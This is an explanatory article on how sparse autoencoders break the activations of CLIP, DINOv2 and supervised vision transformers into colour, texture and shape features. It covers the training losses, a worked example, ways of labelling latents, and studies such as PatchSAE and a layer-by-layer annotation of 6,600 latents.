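# Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and vision transformers: the shape, colour and texture features they find

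## How a sparse autoencoder takes apart an image encoder

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Other software can use these vectors to classify the picture, find similar ones or describe it in words, but the individual numbers are hard for a person to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train afterwards to represent each vector using a few active units from a large set. They hope that each unit will stand for one thing in the picture, such as redness, a striped surface or a dog's nose. Since 2024, several groups have trained SAEs on the encoders CLIP and DINOv2, and on others that learned from class labels, and have catalogued what the units respond to. The result is always a list of separate features. It is an open question how well such a list can describe properties that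 vary continuously, such as hue, which changes gradually from red through orange to yellow, or the curve of a contour, which can bend by any amount.

### Patches, tokens and layers

Most of these encoders are vision transformers (ViTs). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language processing with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a language model treats a word. An image of $H \times W$ pixels in patches of $P \times P$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so the usual 224-pixel image in 16-pixel patches gives $14 \times 14 = 196$. Each patch holds $16 \times 16$ pixels in three colour channels, or 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns these into a vector of fixed length, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position to produce a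 token. An extra token, the class token, starts with no image content and accumulates information about the whole image as it passes through the network, making 197 tokens in total.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token takes in information from the others, and a small network that works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. ViT-Base has 12 layers and vectors of length 768, so a single image produces $12 \times 197 = 2{,}364$ vectors. These vectors are called activations, and a sparse autoencoder normally trains on the activations from only one layer.

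The choice of layer limits which features a sparse autoencoder can find. Before the first attention step, a token contains image information only from its own 16-pixel square, such as a colour, part of an edge or a few threads of fabric. A token can represent the outline of a whole cup only after attention has added information from neighbouring squares.

### What the encoders learn from

A supervised ViT learns from labelled images. A classifier reads the class token after the last layer, and training adjusts the whole network until the classifier picks the right category. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on up to 303 million images in 18,000 categories.

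CLIP learns from text paired with images rather than from fixed categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. The two encoders turn a batch of $N$ pairs into $N$ image vectors and $N$ text vectors. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. In a batch of 32,768 pairs, each image vector has to match its own caption better than 32,767 others, so encoding any visual detail that people mention in captions helps.

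DINOv2 learns from images alone. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) argued in *DINOv2* that captions only approximate what is in an image, so a network trained with captions may not learn pixel-level information. They trained on 142 million images with two copies of the network. The "student" learns to match the output of the "teacher", whose weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. In one task, the two copies receive different crops of the same image and the student has to match the teacher's class token. In another, some of the student's patches are masked out and it has to match the teacher's output for those patches. Siméoni (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled up this recipe and added a method that keeps patch-level features from degrading during long training.

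Judging from their training tasks, CLIP should therefore retain what people put into words, and DINOv2 should retain more of the local geometry. Only examining their dictionaries can confirm this guess.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Collecting the images for which one of an activation's 768 numbers is highest usually doesn't reveal what that number represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows a CLIP neuron (one coordinate of the activation) that responds most strongly to images ranging from cellphones to rulers. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, so a high value doesn't show which of them is present.

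The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions, and found that when each feature was rare enough, the networks stored more than two by using overlapping directions. Overlap causes little interference when two rare features seldom occur together. A 768-dimensional space has only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If an encoder stores features along such directions, each feature spreads over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, since a network with only a handful of features would also have them if the feature directions did not line up with the neurons. In both cases, the remedy is to look for directions instead of single neurons,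 and to allow more directions than there are neurons.

The search for such directions is much older than the networks. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field described patches of natural photographs as sums of a few elements from a learned set, and the learned elements were small oriented edges. Most later work on dictionary learning builds on theirs, as Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) recount in *Archetypal SAE*. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder that keeps only its $k$ strongest units, also on images. In 2023 researchers began applying the method to the internal activations of language models instead of raw data, and by June 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4. The same year, Fry, Daujotas and others brought the method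 back to vision by applying the language-model recipe to CLIP.

### Encoder, code, decoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. Write $x$ for one activation, a vector of length $d$. The encoder subtracts a learned offset, multiplies by a matrix and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. This gives the code $z$, with one number, zero or positive, for each of $n$ latents. The decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix and adds the offset back, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

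$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is an atom, the direction that its latent adds to the reconstruction. Together, the atoms make up the dictionary, which is large. For example, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) used an expansion factor of 64 on CLIP, which gave $768 \times 64 = 49{,}152$ latents.

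With that many atoms a network could rebuild any activation in countless ways, most of them unreadable. Training therefore has to favour codes with few non-zero entries. The older version does so with a penalty on the sum of the code, the L1 norm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The atoms must keep length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms. Gao and colleagues point out that the penalty also pulls every active latent towards zero, including those that should be strong.

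The TopK version drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero and minimises the reconstruction error alone:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

TopK gives every token exactly $k$ active latents, whether the patch shows blank sky or a crowded street. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by keeping the $m \times k$ largest values across a batch of $m$ inputs, so each input gets $k$ latents only on average. Many versions also need an extra loss term to revive dead latents, which have stopped responding to any input. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary's latents could die without countermeasures.

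### A patch rebuilt from two atoms

In a small example, activations have length 3 and the dictionary has four atoms, so there are more atoms than dimensions. The offset is zero and the encoder matrix is the transpose of the decoder matrix, so the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom. One patch has the activation $x = (2.2,\ 2.1,\ 1.0)$. Suppose someone has labelled each latent with what the patches that activate it most have in common.

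| Latent | Strongest patches show | Atom | Dot product with $x$ | TopK code, $k = 2$ | L1 code, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red surfaces | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | stripes | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | round outlines | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | green surfaces | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.46 | 0 | 0 |

TopK keeps latents 1 and 2, and the decoder adds up their atoms:

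$$\hat{x} = 3.0 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1.0 \times (0,\ 0,\ 1) = (1.8,\ 2.4,\ 1.0)$$

The two atoms describe the patch as strongly red and somewhat striped. The remainder is $(0.4,\ -0.3,\ 0)$. Its squared length is 0.25, against 10.25 for the activation, so the two atoms miss 2.4% of the activation's squared length. The missing part is the faint round outline, which a larger $k$ would have kept.

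Under the L1 loss, a different code is best. An encoder offset of −0.5 on every latent produces it by removing latent 3 and shrinking latents 1 and 2 by half a unit each. The squared error triples to 0.75, but the code's sum falls from 4.0 to 3.0, so the total loss is 3.75, compared with 4.25 for the unshrunk pair. The code now understates how red the patch is because the L1 penalty favours smaller activations.

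The same arithmetic gives the two standard measures, sparsity and reconstruction quality. Sparsity, written $L_0$, is the average number of active latents per token, which is 2 here. Reconstruction quality is reported either as the share of the activation that the atoms miss or as one minus that share, usually written $R^2$. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of every layer of three ViTs, accepted only dictionaries that missed less than 15% of the activation.

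Neither number measures whether a person can make sense of the latents. Gao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a dictionary of unlimited size with $k = 1$ could place an atom at every point of the space and score perfectly on both, yet have no structure. The problem also arises in less extreme cases. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on several image encoders and compared the common quality measures, including reconstruction and sparsity, with a score for how well a verbal explanation predicts a latent's activity. The measures did not correlate with that score or with one another.

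### How a latent gets its name

Training produces numbered latents without labels, and people or other models name them afterwards. The simplest way is to run a large set of images through the encoder and the autoencoder and look at the images that activate a latent most. Lim and colleagues add a mask that brightens the patches where the latent is active. If forty images share only a yellow flower and the mask brightens the petals, the latent is easy to name. Whole images help little in early layers, where a latent may respond to a single patch in each image. In the residual replacement study, annotators therefore see crops of the patches that activate the latent most, next to the images and their class labels.

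A language model can label the latents in place of an annotator. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), GPT-5.5 writes a short label for each latent from the 25 images that activate it most strongly. Chiaburu and colleagues also test their labels. One model captions every patch, and a second infers a concept from the captions and activations of five strongly activating images. A model then predicts the activation of each patch in ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, given only the concept and the captions. The latent's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

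CLIP's latents can be named without images. Its image and text vectors share one space, so an atom from a dictionary trained on its final output can be compared directly with words. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, ran the 20,000 most frequent English words through the text encoder and gave each latent the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to its atom. The names included "turquoise", "pink" and "striped", and they fit the images from four datasets that activated these latents most strongly. However, every latent gets a word even when the best match is poor, and in the group's user study people found the latents with poor matches harder to make sense of. There is also no common word for an edge tilted at 20 degrees, so the method works worst for the latents that describe shape most precisely. DINOv2 has no text encoder, so the method can't be used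 on it directly.

Human annotations can also help find the latents that match a given concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start with photographs in which people have already marked attributes, then look for the latents whose on-off pattern best fits each attribute. Sometimes no single latent matches an attribute. Their example is "striped belly", which may be split into one latent for stripes and one for the belly region, an effect called feature splitting.

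All the methods that start from a latent's strongest examples show where its response peaks but not how far it extends. A latent that responds most strongly to scarlet, and half as strongly to orange, will be labelled "red".

### Colour, texture and shape

The residual replacement study defined its categories before annotation began. A latent counts as colour if its patches share a coloration or an abrupt change of colour, and as texture if they share a repetitive pattern. The study separated "line", a straight or curved structure within a patch, from "shape", a distinct geometric figure such as a circle. Combining these two is more convenient, so here "shape" means any arrangement of contours, from a single bend to a full outline. Texture is then a local pattern that repeats, and colour is what remains when both pattern and contour are ignored. The boundaries between these categories are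 not sharp. One dark line is a contour and twenty parallel lines are a texture, but careful annotators will disagree about some cases in between.

Shape, colour and texture all vary continuously. Colour varies in hue, which is circular, and in saturation and lightness. Stripes vary in spacing, angle and contrast, and contours vary in direction and curvature. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary, however, is a discrete set of latents.

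The strength of a latent is a continuous number, but it is a poor measure of hue. A weak response from the "red" latent could mean a pale red, a small red area or a strong orange, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which. Klotz and colleagues deliberately discard the strengths, and they count a latent as badly disentangled if its different strengths stand for different concepts.

Suppose that an encoder represents hue as a circle in some plane of its activation space, a simple example of a concept manifold, with red and yellow at right angles and orange halfway between. A dictionary with atoms for red and yellow can reconstruct an orange activation of length 1 from 0.71 of each, which uses two latents and gives an L1 penalty of 1.41. With a separate atom for orange, it needs only one latent and the penalty falls to 1. Training for either kind of sparsity therefore favours dividing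 the circle into pieces, which is called tiling. The reduction in the L1 penalty shrinks quickly as atoms are added. For a hue halfway between red and orange, mixing those two atoms gives a penalty of 1.08, so another atom for that hue would lower it by only 0.08. The fineness of the tiling should then depend on how many latents the dictionary has and how often such intermediate hues appear in the training images. Nothing in the circle itself determines where one tile should end and the next begin, so two training runs could well divide it in different places.

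## PatchSAE on CLIP: colours, objects and printed words located in the image

The earliest sparse autoencoders on CLIP described whole photographs. In April 2024 Hugo Fry trained one on the class token of the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14, using about a million pictures from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. *Module saev*, the documentation of a software package for training such autoencoders, places Fry's at layer 22 and lists it as the first public work of this kind on a vision transformer. The autoencoder had 65,536 latents, and an image activated 26 of them on average.

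Fry examined the sixteen images that activated each latent most and found latents for the First World War, the 1950s, France, tennis, rain and museum exhibits. Fry classed two latents as texture, one responding to pixelation and the other to chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens can leave along edges. Both flaws tend to affect a whole photograph. A dictionary trained on the class token can detect pixelation, or a connection to Italy, without showing where in the picture it appears. The images that most activated the "Italy" latent included a photograph of a dog, apparently because its watermark contained a web address ending in ".it".

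The vast majority of latents were much harder to interpret. They responded rarely, weakly and to unrelated images, and their encoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. When Fry trained a dictionary a quarter of the size, one image activated 6,458 of its 16,384 latents. Fry suspected that ImageNet, where 118 of the 1,000 classes are dogs, was too narrow to need so many latents.

In *CLIP ViT L scope*, Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal used a broader set of images, 4.5 million from the web collection LAION-2B. They trained eight autoencoders, also called CLIP-Scope, at different depths of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and included the patch tokens. Each autoencoder has 65,536 latents and keeps the 32 strongest for every token. The eight recover 64% to 76% of the variance in the activations. Patches near the border of the image were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, presumably because the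 main subject is usually in the middle.

GPT-4o did a sorting task to test whether the latents were distinct. It saw two grids, each showing the nine images that most activated one latent, and had to match another image to the right grid. Its accuracy was 73% at layer 11, 74% at layer 14, 87% at layer 17, 91% at layer 20 and 86% at layer 22, compared with 50% for guessing. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, the post announcing the release, suggests layer 20 as an alternative to the more commonly used layer 22, but cautions that it demonstrates nothing to a high degree of rigour.

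Pairing latents at random made the task easier. Most pairs probably had little in common, and a latent that mixes boats with mushrooms is still easy to tell from one for tennis. The task did not require GPT-4o to distinguish scarlet from orange. It also used only the class token, which carries little information about the image in early layers. At layer 2, only two of the 2,048 latents examined responded to ten or more of the 500,000 test images. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal therefore could not score layers 2, 5 and 8, where one would look first for simple colours and textures.

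### From patches to a map of the image

Lim and colleagues designed their autoencoder, PatchSAE, to show where in an image each latent is active. They trained it on the activations after layer 11 of 12 in a smaller CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16, using all 197 tokens of each ImageNet picture. The dictionary has 49,152 latents, and the L1 penalty has a weight of 0.00008.

The sparsity depends on that weight, small as it is. In trials on the class token of ViT-L/14, Lim and colleagues found about 29 active latents per image with the penalty at this weight, fewer than 6 with a weight ten times larger, and more than 17,500 with no penalty. Patches have more active latents than class tokens do. In the main PatchSAE dictionary, an average token has about 149, against 25 when only class tokens are used in training. That is only 0.3% of the dictionary, but it means that a patch called "yellow" has well over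 a hundred other active latents.

The map takes little computation. For each latent, the autoencoder gives one activation per patch, forming a 14 × 14 grid. Multiplying each patch's pixels by its activation applies a soft mask, which darkens patches where the latent is inactive, dims those where it is weakly active, and leaves the rest clearly visible.

To describe a whole image, Lim and colleagues count patches. Write $h_{i,j}[s]$ for the activation of latent $s$ on patch $j$ of image $i$. A patch counts as active if this exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which they set to 0.2. The score of the image is the number of active patches, and the score of a class $c$ is the sum over its images:

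$$a_i[s] = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big(h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big), \qquad a_c[s] = \sum_{i \in c} a_i[s]$$

A dataset's score is likewise the sum over all its images. Suppose a latent for yellow reaches 1.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 on four patches of an image and zero everywhere else. The mask shows the first patch brightest and the fourth almost black. Three patches count as active, because 0.1 falls below the threshold. If the class has only one other image, with ten active patches, the class scores 13.

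The count measures area regardless of how far activations exceed the threshold, so a wide, faintly yellow wall scores higher than a small, vivid lemon. To choose the images used for naming a latent, PatchSAE averages the latent's activation over all patches and keeps the images with the highest average, which also favours things that fill the frame.

A bright patch in a mask shows which token carries the information, but the pixels that caused it may lie elsewhere, because by layer 11 attention has had many chances to move information between patches. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) checked similar masks against outlines that people had drawn. They trained the autoencoder on a larger CLIP model and used 2,000 images from ADE20K, a dataset that labels every pixel with one of 150 categories such as sky, animal or building. For each category, they chose the latent that best fitted the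 training images. The masks averaged 0.399 on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, while attention maps from two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and BLIP-2, scored 0.302 and 0.098. The latents did best on large regions such as lakes. These scores support using the masks to locate objects and scenery roughly. ADE20K has no outlines for "yellow" or "striped", so the evidence for colour and texture still comes only from examples that people have looked at.

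### Yellow, a net and the word MILK

Lim and colleagues compare two photographs of hens to show how latents respond to different things in an image. One latent is active on the bird in both photographs, and the ImageNet images that activate it most are of hens. Among the latents active in only one photograph, one represents yellow and another a net, and the masks show which patches activate each. They also show latents for a dog's nose, yellow flowers, dogs with black, white and brown coats, and a visual style shared by otherwise unrelated pictures.

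The hen comparison illustrates separate features well, because the dictionary represents "yellow" apart from the yellow object. But Lim and colleagues picked three interpretable latents for each photograph from the ten most active, so the comparison doesn't show how interpretable a typical latent is. The same dictionary also has latents that combine colour with an object, such as those for "yellow flowers" and for dogs with three-coloured coats. A yellow flower could therefore activate a latent for yellow, a latent for yellow flowers, or both.

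The published examples are the images that activate the latent most strongly, so they don't show how far a colour can be from yellow and still activate it. Testing that would require a series of patches that change from yellow through orange to red in small steps.

Some latents respond to writing. One detects the printed word MILK, and others respond both to a word and to pictures of what it means. Lim and colleagues give "tooth", "cupcake", "Christmas" and "blue" as examples. Black letters spelling "blue" have no blue pixels, so a latent that responds to them as well as to blue surfaces can't be measuring hue alone. It is closer to the idea of blue, as a caption might use the word. This fits CLIP's training on captions, since a printed label can help match an image to its caption just as a coloured surface can.

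It is less clear how much of this holds in earlier layers. Lim and colleagues trained three more autoencoders, on layers 2, 5 and 8, and examined one patch of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge at these layers and at layer 11. At layer 11 the strongest latents represented the bridge. At layers 5 and 8 they responded to its triangular shape. At layer 2 they were harder to interpret and seemed to depend more on the individual token than on anything in the scene. This is a single patch, but it suggests that the network has a separate feature for the shape before it identifies the object.

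Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, did the same for six layers of the larger ViT-L. They found colours and simple textures in early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes towards the end. They illustrate this order with chosen latents, and the residual replacement study examines it with systematic hand annotation. PatchSAE's main dictionary therefore comes from a depth where objects and scenes should dominate, and its yellow and blue latents represent the colour information that remains after ten earlier layers.

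### Why a clean colour latent looks disordered

The 49,152 latents have too many examples for anyone to look at them all, so Lim and colleagues use summary statistics, including how often and how strongly each latent activates, to decide where to look. Plotted by these two measures, the latents form two large clusters with a small one in between. Many latents in the rare and weak cluster have no recognisable theme, as in Fry's dictionary. More of the frequent and strong latents are interpretable, though Lim and colleagues don't estimate how many.

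A third statistic, label entropy, measures how widely a latent's strongest images spread over the ImageNet classes. Add up the latent's activation for each class and divide by the total. This gives each class $c$ a share $p_c$, and the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

If all the activation comes from one class, that class has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If it comes equally from eight classes, each share is 1/8 and the entropy is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. If 90% comes from one class and 10% from another, the entropy is 0.33.

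Low label entropy is a good sign for a latent that represents an object class, but a bad sign for one that represents a colour or texture. A latent that responds to every blue surface and nothing else is monosemantic, yet it should activate strongly on images of birds, jeans, cars and butterflies, and each additional class raises its entropy. If the entropy were zero, the latent would probably be detecting one blue species or product. The same applies to textures, since stripes occur on zebras, shirts and deckchairs.

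Lim and colleagues try to recover some of the difference by using the standard deviation of the class numbers. ImageNet orders its classes by meaning, so related classes usually have numbers close together. The table shows both statistics for four invented latents, each activated equally strongly by eight images.

| What the latent responds to | Classes of its eight images | Label entropy | Standard deviation of class numbers |
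|---|---|---|---|
| one breed of dog | all the same | 0 | 0 |
| dogs in general | eight consecutive numbers | 2.08 | 2.3 |
| blue surfaces | eight numbers, 100 apart | 2.08 | 229 |
| several unrelated things | eight numbers, 100 apart | 2.08 | 229 |

The standard deviation separates latents for dogs from latents for blue surfaces, as Lim and colleagues intended, but it can't separate latents for blue surfaces from those that respond to unrelated images. A researcher who kept only low-entropy latents would keep those for hens and dog breeds but discard those for colours and textures along with the noise. Strength and frequency help a little, because high-entropy latents that activate frequently and strongly often respond to a shared style, but someone still has to look at the images to tell the rest apart.

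In their later tool, Lim and colleagues hide the top 2% of latents by frequency and by average strength. They reason that a latent active in most images tends to have unrelated things among its strongest examples. This is sensible, but it could also hide a latent for a very common attribute, such as grey or plain smooth surfaces.

### Switching latents off

A latent can have a convincing name without affecting what CLIP does. CLIP can sort pictures into classes it was never trained on. Its text encoder turns each class name, placed in 80 template sentences, into a vector, and the picture gets the class whose vector is most similar to its own. To test whether latents affect this classification, Lim and colleagues set chosen PatchSAE latents to zero, replaced the activations at layer 11 with the decoded reconstruction, and ran the rest of the network.

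The unmodified encoder classified 68.25% of images correctly across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Using the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction from all latents lowered accuracy to 64.82%, so the information missing from the reconstruction accounts for about 3.4 percentage points. Setting every latent to zero lowered accuracy to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

In the more informative tests, Lim and colleagues removed only some of the latents. They used the patch counts to find the latents most typical of each class. Removing these lowered accuracy sharply, and removing more of them lowered it further. Removing the same number of random latents, or of latents common throughout the dataset, made little difference unless they removed many. They also tried keeping only the class-typical latents, and accuracy rose with the number kept.

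The removal result is good evidence that the class-typical latents carry information necessary for classification. The opposite test, which keeps those latents and removes others, is weaker evidence because the correct answer is used to select which latents to keep. For a picture of a hen, the test keeps the latents most typical of hens and removes many that might have led to the choice of another bird, which makes classification easier.

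Neither test isolates colour or texture, because Lim and colleagues grouped latents by rank without sorting them into colours, textures and objects. A yellow latent may well rank high for lemons and school buses, but it would be grouped with any texture or object latents of similar rank. The small effect of removing common latents doesn't show that colour is unimportant, since a classifier can often recognise a hen by its outline without its colour. Later studies have selected individual attributes, such as blue feathers in *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) and blond hair in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025).

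### What adaptation changes, and the exception for textures

Lim and colleagues built PatchSAE to study what happens when people adapt CLIP to a new task. They used MaPLe, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adds a few learnable tokens to the inputs of the image and text encoders. Training these tokens on a handful of labelled pictures per class often improves accuracy a great deal. The tokens might do this by making the encoder detect things it previously missed, or by linking what it already detects to the right class names.

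Because the weights stay the same, one dictionary can describe the encoder before and after adaptation. Lim and colleagues checked this by training a second autoencoder on the adapted model, and the results were consistent. They then compared the most active latents for each class on eleven datasets. The table covers the half of each dataset's classes used to train MaPLe, and its counts are normalised averages per class.

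| Dataset | Latents high before and after | Latents that fell | Latents that rose | Accuracy of CLIP | Accuracy with MaPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (mostly objects) | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.88% | 73.80% |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.32% | 88.07% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.12% | 75.17% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.61% | 73.07% |

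Flowers102 shows the usual pattern most clearly. Adaptation raises accuracy by almost 32 points while the leading latents hardly change. For one species, the king protea, Lim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between the latent activations before and after adaptation. Plain CLIP misclassifies the species and the adapted model classifies it correctly, even though both have the same few leading latents. The researchers conclude that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. EuroSAT is the only task where they found a notable number of new concepts, and for its herbaceous vegetation class the correlation is only 0.82.

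The conclusion "the same concepts, better connected" is only mostly true for texture. In the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD), whose categories are words for surfaces such as "striped", "dotted" and "woven", about 16% of the latents that are high after adaptation are ones that rose. The share is 37% for EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, and at most about 2% for each of the other nine datasets. A plausible explanation is that plain CLIP responds to a knitted surface mainly as a jumper or a scarf, and the learned tokens strengthen latents for the surface itself.

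The counts alone can't confirm this, because they don't show what the rising latents represent. A rise also doesn't always improve accuracy much, or at all. On the half of DTD's categories that MaPLe did not train on, even more latents rose, 2.02 per class, but accuracy went only from 53.44% to 55.62%. On the EuroSAT categories it did not train on, 2.30 latents rose per class and accuracy fell by almost seven points. Some of the change may come from the learned tokens shifting CLIP's response to any picture that resembles the training set.

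Choi and Lim tested more directly whether single latents correspond to textures. For each DTD category, they used the training images to pick the single latent that best predicted it and set a threshold, then tested both on new images. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Textures averaged 0.57, compared with 0.83 for objects in the Caltech101 dataset. A language model that judged the same textures from written captions scored at most 0.40, partly because captions often say "pattern" where the label says "dotted". Across six datasets, including faces, actions and backgrounds, a latent's strength also correlated at 0.71 with CLIP's measure of how well the image matches the label.

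Choi and Lim attribute the lower texture score to CLIP, since a dictionary can only find what CLIP represents. The MaPLe comparison supports this, as plain CLIP correctly classifies only about 53% of DTD images, compared with 93% for Caltech101. The labels are probably part of the reason too. DTD has separate categories for "banded", "lined" and "striped", and for "dotted" and "polka-dotted", although these patterns overlap. Feature splitting would also lower the score, because the test allows only one latent per label. A dictionary with separate latents for wide, narrow and diagonal stripes would score poorly on "striped", even if each latent fired only on its own kind of stripe.

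## 6,600 hand-labelled features across the layers of three vision transformers

PatchSAE's main dictionary covers one late layer of CLIP, and its evidence about earlier layers comes from a single patch of one photograph. Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University examined the earlier layers far more thoroughly in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer of three encoders and labelled 200 latents per layer by hand, 6,600 in all.

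The encoders are a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. All three are ViT-Base size, and all the autoencoders were trained on ImageNet, so the main difference between the encoders is what they originally learned from. DINOv2 also has slightly smaller patches (14 pixels instead of 16) and a few extra "register" tokens that don't correspond to any patch. The study covers 11 layers of each encoder, numbered 0 to 10. In its notation, L5#156 is latent 156 in layer 5.

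There was no agreed dictionary size for vision transformers, so Kim and colleagues tried many combinations of the number of latents $f$ and the number of active latents $k$. A formula borrowed from work on language models fitted the reconstruction loss well, explaining at least 99% of its variation at every layer:

$$L(f,k) = \exp\big(\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_f \log f + \gamma \log k \log f\big) + \exp\big(\zeta + \eta \log k\big)$$

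The second term depends only on $k$, so this part of the error remains however large the dictionary becomes. Deeper layers generally needed more latents, or more active ones, to reach the same quality, except for the last two layers, which needed fewer.

### Blind ratings of latents and neurons

Kim and colleagues tested whether the latents were easier to understand than the encoder's own neurons by rating a mix of visualisations of both, 640 per layer, without knowing which was which. For each one, raters answered whether it was interpretable with "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0), and added a short explanation. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same task for about two hours each, because researchers might see patterns that others would not. Both groups gave the latents clearly higher scores than the neurons at every layer.

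The scores were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Some middle-layer latents responded to the narrow space between two objects, and others to vanishing points, where parallel lines in a scene seem to meet. These patterns take effort to recognise. A vanishing-point latent may be monosemantic and still get a "maybe" from someone who sees a railway, a corridor and a street and isn't thinking about perspective. The lower scores may therefore reflect how few everyday words there are for geometry as much as any lack of monosemanticity.

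### From colour and line to objects

The annotators sorted latents into eleven categories. Four are colour, texture, line and shape, with corners and curves falling under line or shape. "Object" latents respond to concrete things and their parts, such as sky or a dog's nose, and "semantic" latents respond to a consistent idea that may have no single name. "Background" latents cover everything except the main object, and "positional" latents respond to a fixed place in the frame. The last three categories are for latents with a clear pattern that fits nowhere else, several unrelated patterns, or no clear pattern.

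In the supervised ViT, colour and line latents are concentrated in the early layers, and object latents become more prominent in deeper layers. CLIP and DINOv2 show a similar pattern. The table gives examples that Kim and colleagues labelled while tracing individual predictions.

| Layers | Supervised ViT | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | green, L-shaped corners, stripes, diagonal lines | backgrounds | white, grey, the lines between keys |
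| 2–3 | curves, fur, letters and digits | uniform blue, the surface of a tennis ball, curves | fur, curves |
| 4–6 | animal foreheads, round shapes | round objects, telephone keypads | animal eyes, round repeated shapes |
| 7–8 | round fruit, cats' eyes | balls, round clocks | beaks, keyboards |
| 9–10 | Granny Smith apples, graffiti | clocks, wires | hares' faces, characters on keys |

The CLIP column starts differently, with first latents that respond to the background in three of the four predictions the study illustrates (a tennis ball, a wall clock and an oscilloscope). At layer 0 a token contains little information about its surroundings, so these latents probably respond to plain, even patches. Four examples per encoder are too few to establish that the encoders really differ.

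In the supervised ViT, for example, whether the lettering on a street sign counts as texture or shape depends on the layer. The latents active on the lettering represent a stripe pattern at layer 0, diagonal lines at layer 1, curves at layer 2, and letters and digits from layer 3 onward.

Textures persist in the late layers but become more closely tied to particular objects. The circuit for a tabby cat includes a fur texture at layer 1, while layer 9 has separate latents for a cat's stripes and for animal fur. PatchSAE's late dictionary similarly has latents for yellow flowers and three-coloured dogs.

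Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found much the same order when they automatically labelled individual neurons in the same three kinds of encoder and in a fourth, MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. They ran 113,305 images through each encoder and gave each neuron the word, out of 20,000, that best matched the images that activated it most strongly, according to CLIP. They then kept only the better-matched neurons, a little over 300 of the 768 in each layer.

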